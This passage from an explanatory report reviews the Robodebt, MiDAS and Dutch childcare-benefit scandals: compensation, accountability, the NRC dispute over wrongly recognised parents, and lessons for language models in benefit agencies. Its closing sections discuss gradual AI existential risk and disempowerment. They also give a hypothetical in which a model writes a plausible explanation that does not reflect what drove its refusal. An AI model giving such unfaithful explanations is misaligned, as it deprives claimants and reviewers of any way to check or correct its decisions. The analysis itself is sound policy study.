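In Cahoo, the officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. In January 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the claim that officials had denied people a fair process, because the right to notice and a hearing before losing property was clearly established. The plaintiffs still had to connect each defendant with what had happened to them, which was difficult because the agency, two contractors and successive directors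 had divided the work. No court had awarded the five plaintiffs damages when the appeals court ruled on the case again in 2023.

### The Dutch recovery operation

Australia and Michigan each settled with large groups of people, while the Netherlands chose to assess every parent individually. Ministerie van Financiën's *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen periode mei* (2025) sets out the Dutch formula. A recognised victim gets back what the department wrongly reclaimed, plus 25 per cent for financial losses and €500 for every six months the problem lasted. The minimum is €30,000.

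Take the parent who had to repay €12,000 because she paid her childminder €100 too little. If ten years passed between the first bad news and the recovery decision, the formula gives

12,000 + 3,000 + 20 × 500 = €25,000

and the minimum raises this to €30,000. About 60 per cent of recognised victims received exactly that amount.

| | Average payment | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Robodebt, 2021 settlement | A$284 | Compensation on top of the refund |
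| Robodebt, 2026 settlement | A$3,800 | Further compensation for people who registered |
| Bauserman, 2024 | US$6,700 | Losses beyond the state's earlier refunds |
| Dutch recovery operation | €40,400 | The refund and basic compensation together |

Dutch families can also get help with debts and support from their municipality, and their children receive between €2,000 and €10,000 each. The ministry estimates that families that used every scheme received an average of about €117,500, not counting compensation for further damage.

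The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to written answers in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Only €1.7 billion of this was basic compensation. The total comes to about €158,000 for each of the 43,753 parents recognised by then, nearly four times the average award. The difference went on the other schemes and on running the operation. The budget is now heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

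Individual assessment was slow. Almost 70,000 parents applied, and the recovery body took until the end of 2025 to finish nearly all its main assessments. At a quick first check, it had rejected 14,805 parents whom it later recognised as victims. At the end of 2025 it still had 8,703 objections to decide. Judges had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79 per cent).

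The Dutch government often had to pay penalties for being late, but in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. In July, the Ministerie van Financiën conceded that the system for compensating further damage could not handle so many parents in time and had therefore not complied with the law.

Most of the remaining work is on claims for that further damage, such as lost income, medical costs or the forced sale of a home. More than 20,000 parents had filed claims by June 2026, and the ministry expects about 26,000 in all. One official committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to work through its queue, so the ministry has been moving parents to two quicker routes. One is the ministry's online service, which can make an offer after a month. The other is a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, a member of the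 royal family, where parents tell their story and the foundation works out an amount.

Four in five parents choose the foundation, although it takes about three times as long. It completes around 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). At 300 a month, the foundation would need about two years to clear the 7,250 requests it had in July 2026, even if no more arrived.

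Sandra Palmen, whose 2017 memo had urged managers to compensate the CAF 11 parents, has been the junior minister in charge of the recovery since December 2024, apart from a short break. She still aims to complete the financial compensation by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that she is not expected to meet this deadline, and that she put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million. MPs complained that she had offered no concrete plan to speed up the recovery.

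### Whether 20,000 recognised parents were victims

On 15 June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. It relied on internal emails and memos and on seven people closely involved in the assessments, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

The dispute is about old letters from the benefits department to parents. When a childcare provider's annual statement was missing or did not match a parent's application, the department wrote to the parent for information. If she did not answer, it sent a reminder and then a "stop letter" before ending the benefit. If the department had stopped a benefit without giving the parent a chance to respond, the recovery body considered that a sign of bias. When a parent said she had received no letters and the recovery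 body had none on file, it believed her.

The department had kept records of its letters. NRC's sources said that officials had warned from the beginning that many of these parents had been sent letters, and that successive junior ministers had known about the records but blocked their use. The sources attributed this to a fear of appearing to treat parents unfairly again. Palmen (2026), by contrast, told parliament that staff had raised doubts before 2024, but that the first concrete sign of a usable set of records came in the summer of 2024. She then asked the government's internal auditors to examine the records. In February 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that it considered the information accurate and complete.

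Palmen rejected NRC's figure. She first argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent responded. This seems inconsistent with her other answers, which describe the records as covering replies too. She also thought it unlikely that replies sent through the bulk process had gone missing on a large scale, and said that 87 per cent of parents had responded to the first letter or the reminder. The records could still be incomplete in some cases, for example where parents had taken their papers to a tax office counter and staff had not registered them properly.

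Her second argument is stronger. An apparently missing letter was one possible reason for finding bias, never a separate ground for compensation. Other reasons included an excessively broad demand for documents or a refusal over a trivial irregularity. A parent who had received every letter might therefore still qualify because of bias, because the rules had been too harsh, or because the tax administration had wrongly accused her of intent or gross negligence.

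Neither side can prove its case with the existing data, because the recovery body did not systematically record the circumstances behind each finding of bias. It recognised about 34,000 parents on grounds of institutional bias for at least one year. If all of NRC's 20,000 belong to that group, nearly six in ten of those findings were unjustified. The auditors looked up the letters and replies recorded for 130 such parents, but it was not their task to judge whether the parents were victims.

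Palmen will not reopen the files. She considers it impractical and says it would cause great unrest among parents, whom the government had promised not to reassess once it had recognised them. Officials do use the records in objections and court cases. Parents will keep their money and can still claim for further damage, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If NRC is right, the unjustified payments come to at least €600 million, since each parent received €30,000 or more.

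The benefits department used to reject parents who could not produce a document. The recovery body reversed the burden of proof, accepting parents when it could not produce a document itself. This was a defensible way to treat people the state had wronged, though it predictably led to some false claims. Leaving the records unused once officials knew about them is harder to defend, because NRC's sources said the extra cases had delayed help for the real victims.

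The published totals for the Dutch scandal therefore need careful reading.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---:|---|
| Several thousand | Victims the government expected when it decided on compensation in 2020 |
| 26,000 | Wrongly accused parents, as estimated around the time the cabinet resigned |
| 44,000 | Parents the recovery body has recognised |
| 24,000 at most | Recognised parents who remain if NRC's figure is right |
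| 70,000 | People who have applied |

The 26,000 figure is an older estimate that does not depend on the recovery body's decisions, so NRC's reporting does not directly weaken it. Its closeness to 24,000 does not confirm either number, because the two could include different people. The doubt also applies to other figures based on recognised victims, including the 5,500 whom the risk model had selected for checks. If some of those parents were not victims, the model's part in the scandal was even smaller.

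### Who paid a personal price

Dutch politicians lost office, but prosecutors charged no one. In May 2020 the finance ministry itself reported the tax administration for possible discrimination and for knowingly demanding money that people did not owe, which is a crime when officials do it. In January 2021 the public prosecution service decided not to open a criminal investigation. The parents' complaint against the five ministers did not lead to a prosecution either. The Data Protection Authority fined the ministry a total of €6.45 million, so taxpayers bore the cost.

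More evidence may emerge from an independent investigation into a digital archive at the finance ministry whose sensitive documents did not reach the second parliamentary inquiry. Palmen told NPO Radio 1 that the ministry should have disclosed the matter sooner.

In Australia, officials faced the heaviest personal consequences. Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services, resigned from a senior defence post in July 2023, two weeks after the royal commission reported. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It attributed 12 of these breaches to Campbell and 13 to her successor, Renée Leon. Those still in government faced penalties such as fines and demotion, but the commission could not punish those who had left, including Campbell and Leon.

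The National Anti-Corruption Commission found two officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, corrupt in 2026, but neither faced prosecution. Brown noted in *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* that the commission also made no recommendations.

Michigan had no comparable inquiry into individuals. Moffet-Massey kept a job with the state, and no official faced criminal charges over the false findings. The state had charged 186 claimants but later dropped the cases.

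## What the cases suggest about large-scale mistakes by AI

Robodebt and MiDAS applied rules that people had written. The Dutch risk model learned from data, but it played a limited part in the scandal. The three cases therefore provide little direct evidence about learning systems, and none about the language models that benefit agencies have begun to use. Any relevance they have to modern AI comes from how institutions behaved once they relied on the software.

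### The argument from Robodebt and MiDAS to AI

For more than four years, the Australian government made unlawful demands based on income averaging, a rough approximation that a programmer might choose in good faith. Much of the debate about dangerous AI concerns different cases, in which systems pursue aims of their own or people use AI to do harm.

The argument that such cases bear on AI has four steps:

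1. Software can contain a serious design error without anyone intending harm.
2. An institution that depends on a system has reasons not to look for its errors.
3. As software improves, institutions give it more decisions to make.
4. The total harm can therefore grow even while the error rate falls.

A system that decides 20,000 cases a year and gets 10 per cent of them wrong harms 2,000 people, while one that decides 5 million and gets 1 per cent wrong harms 50,000.

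The cases are good evidence that design errors can be made innocently and that institutions avoid looking for them. The idea that better software will take over more decisions is only a forecast, though Robodebt fits it, since the department planned far more reviews than its staff could do by hand. Robodebt was also not purely an accident, because both inquiries found that officials had deliberately deceived others. MiDAS may be a clearer example of innocent error, but Michigan never held a comparable inquiry into what individuals knew.

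### When many agencies share one model

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models or data. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), this happens partly because few of them can afford to build their own systems.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. Two employers who rank applicants separately make different mistakes, so one may hire a good applicant whom the other overlooked, but if they share a ranking that misses her, neither will hire her.

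*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether the same people lose out everywhere when systems share training data or a foundation model, which is a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. Sharing training data reliably had this effect. The results for foundation models were mixed and depended on how the researchers had adapted the models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that a shared algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere.

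Benefit recipients usually deal with a single agency and cannot go elsewhere, so this kind of exclusion existed long before AI. The greater danger for them is that many agencies fail at the same time. Suppose each of the 50 American states runs a benefit system with a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw.

| | 50 separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of states affected | 5 | 5 |
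| Chance that no state is affected | 0.5% | 90% |
| Chance that all 50 are affected | Practically zero | 10% |

Sharing one system makes failure much rarer, but any failure affects the whole country. States also lose the chance to compare their results with a neighbour's, which might have exposed the flaw. But they could pool their money for testing, which might bring the risk well below 10 per cent, and a single repair would help all of them.

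### Harms that accumulate

Some writers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, think AI could cause a catastrophe gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a single decisive event with an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller harms compound and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a related danger, that people will slowly lose influence over the main systems of society as AI comes to outperform human experts in many connected fields.

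*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of accumulative risk to everyday use of AI, which could reinforce biases in institutional decisions. It argues that gradual harms are harder to recognise and to trace to a cause. Robodebt's harm was gradual in this way, because the false debts arrived one letter at a time.

But the Australian harms did not compound. They eventually led to a correction, which included a pause in using automation for welfare claims (Information Age, *Services Australia releases AI and automation strategy*).

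### Why the cases may say little about catastrophe

Each system could do only a few kinds of harm, to a limited group of people. Robodebt could demand money from people who had received benefits, but it could not extend itself to another department or resist being turned off. Michigan's agency director had the automatic fraud findings switched off, and Australia and Michigan later reversed wrong decisions in bulk. Courts, journalists and parliaments did not depend on the software and could act against it, though they acted late. A catastrophe would require all of these protections to fail, and the three cases do not show how that could happen.

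*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says the gradual scenarios make the study of AI risk more realistic but criticises their account of the mechanisms. The benefit cases explain only part of those mechanisms. They show how an institution can repeat an error for years, but not how such errors would add up to a collapse.

The cases are also a biased sample. People study them because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often automated decisions fail. The sample also leaves out faulty systems that nobody has noticed, which biases it in the other direction.

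### Damage that money did not repair

Most of the debts were reversible, but some of the harm that followed from them was not. Money could not undo the deaths connected with Robodebt, the foreclosures in Michigan or any separation of Dutch families that the debts helped to cause.

It also took a long time to stop the wrong decisions, and longer to compensate people.

| | Start | Time until the agency stopped | Compensation |
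|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | 4 years 4 months | Court approved the second settlement after 11 years |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | 1 year 10 months | Court approved the settlement after 10 years |
| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | 2009 | About 10 years | Unfinished after 17 years |
| British child benefit suspensions | August 2025 | Under 3 months | HMRC had cleared 93 per cent of eligible families within about 5 months |

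These delays are the best reply to the objection that the harm was bounded. The Australian government could still cancel false debts after 52 months, but if the system had destroyed something irreplaceable every month, the same delay would have meant 52 months of permanent losses. Anyone who expects institutions to contain a more dangerous error has to explain why they would react faster than they did in Australia and the Netherlands. The British case shows that institutions can react faster, at least when the harm is sudden and obvious. These cases are not evidence that AI will make irreversible mistakes.

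### How benefit agencies use language models

Much of the recent activity is in the United States. From 2027, a federal law will impose stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks on recipients of Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes, and SNAP, the food aid programme. The law has increased states' workload, and they are giving some of this work to AI, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

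In the most cautious uses, a language model helps staff find or interpret the rules. Ohio's unemployment office uses one to search a 470-page policy manual (StateTech, *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews*, 2026). The non-profit Code for America and the AI company Anthropic are developing a similar tool for SNAP caseworkers (GovExec, *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support*, 2026).

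Michigan's health department now uses a tool built on Google's Vertex AI to scan every SNAP case before payment and flag discrepancies, because its staff could check only a small share by hand. Staff still make the decisions. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) explains that a new law makes states pay part of the cost of SNAP if they make too many payment errors, and that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error. As with MiDAS, the state has a financial reason to worry more about overpaying people than about turning them away.

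In March 2026 Nevada was preparing to use a Google system to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. The system drafts a ruling in about five minutes, and a referee then spends 10 to 30 minutes checking it. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the system sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents in tests, and that the agency said it had fixed these faults. The contract requires 90 per cent of the rulings to be correct. At that rate, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts, and if referees caught half of them, 50 people or employers would receive a wrong ruling.

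Outside the United States, agencies describe a smaller role for AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for staff to review. The Dutch risk model also selected claims for staff to review. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* says, "We do not use AI to process claims." But Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* reports that the agency has tried using machine learning to flag possible fraud and decide which debts staff should look at first.

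### What the tests have measured

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Colorado's unemployment office. Eight officials wrote follow-up questions for claimants and employers in 200 old cases, working with a language model in some weeks and without it in others. Reviewers then compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them.

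All eight officials called the model useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per case and did not measurably improve their questions. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the office had originally sent, by 54 per cent to 31. They also preferred the questions officials wrote unaided during the trial to the original ones, by 56 per cent to 26. Anyone who compared only the model's drafts with the original questions would therefore have credited the model with an improvement that officials also made without it. The trial was small and used Llama 3 8B, a model far weaker than today's best models.

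Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well models answer the public's questions about SNAP. As of 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 76.93 per cent. In an earlier round, letting models ask follow-up questions raised the average score from 28.2 to 52.7 per cent, while letting them search the web raised it only to 32.7. The models often lacked information about the person, as Robodebt did when it averaged incomes without payslips. These scores measure the quality of advice, so they are not error rates for agency decisions.

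The clearest figures on fully automatic decisions come from a fixed-rule system that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses to grant benefits to the families of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural flaw, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. At least 2 per cent of the decisions led to improper payments, worth US$2.7 million or more. But the system passes any claim it does not approve to staff, so its errors cost the government money and do not deprive families of benefits.

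Human decisions are often wrong too. Magesh and colleagues cite a finding that 44 per cent of SNAP refusals are incorrect. A model that got 10 per cent of such cases wrong could be a great improvement if its mistakes were no harder to find and correct.

### What language models change

A language model can use evidence that the old systems ignored. MiDAS could not read the form that Nathan Gazza faxed to the agency, but a modern model could read it, compare it with his payslips and point out a contradiction.

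A language model's mistakes are harder to trace than a fixed rule's. An error may depend on how a claimant worded a letter, and no database search will list everyone affected. An agency would have to rerun the old cases or have people review a sample.

A language model's explanations are also harder to check than Robodebt's. Anyone with the tax record could reproduce Robodebt's averages by division, but a language model can write a clear explanation that does not reflect what produced the decision. Suppose a woman leaves her job because of unsafe staffing, and a model drafts a refusal of her benefit claim on the grounds that she never complained to her employer. The referee checks the file, finds no complaint and signs. The model might have recommended refusal even if she had complained, because her letter resembled those in earlier refusals. Checking the stated reason against the file would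 not reveal this, but the agency could add a complaint to the file and see whether the recommendation changes.

Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, raised a similar concern with Congress in *VA Disability Benefits*. Thomas said the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was exploring generative AI for preliminary decisions on disability claims. Even the people who design such systems may not fully understand how they produce an answer, which could make errors harder to detect and appeals more complicated.

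Auditors may also struggle to keep up with changes in AI. The inspector general's review appeared 20 months after the period it covered, but its findings were still relevant because the rules had hardly changed. Companies replace language models every few months, so a similar audit might describe a model the agency no longer uses.

Tribunals were among the few bodies that recognised the errors of Robodebt and MiDAS. With a system like Nevada's, an appeal could repeat the original mistake if the agency used the same model to decide claims and to draft appeal rulings. Buying a second model from another company might not prevent this, since Vals AI found that strong and weak models generally had trouble with the same stages of a claim.
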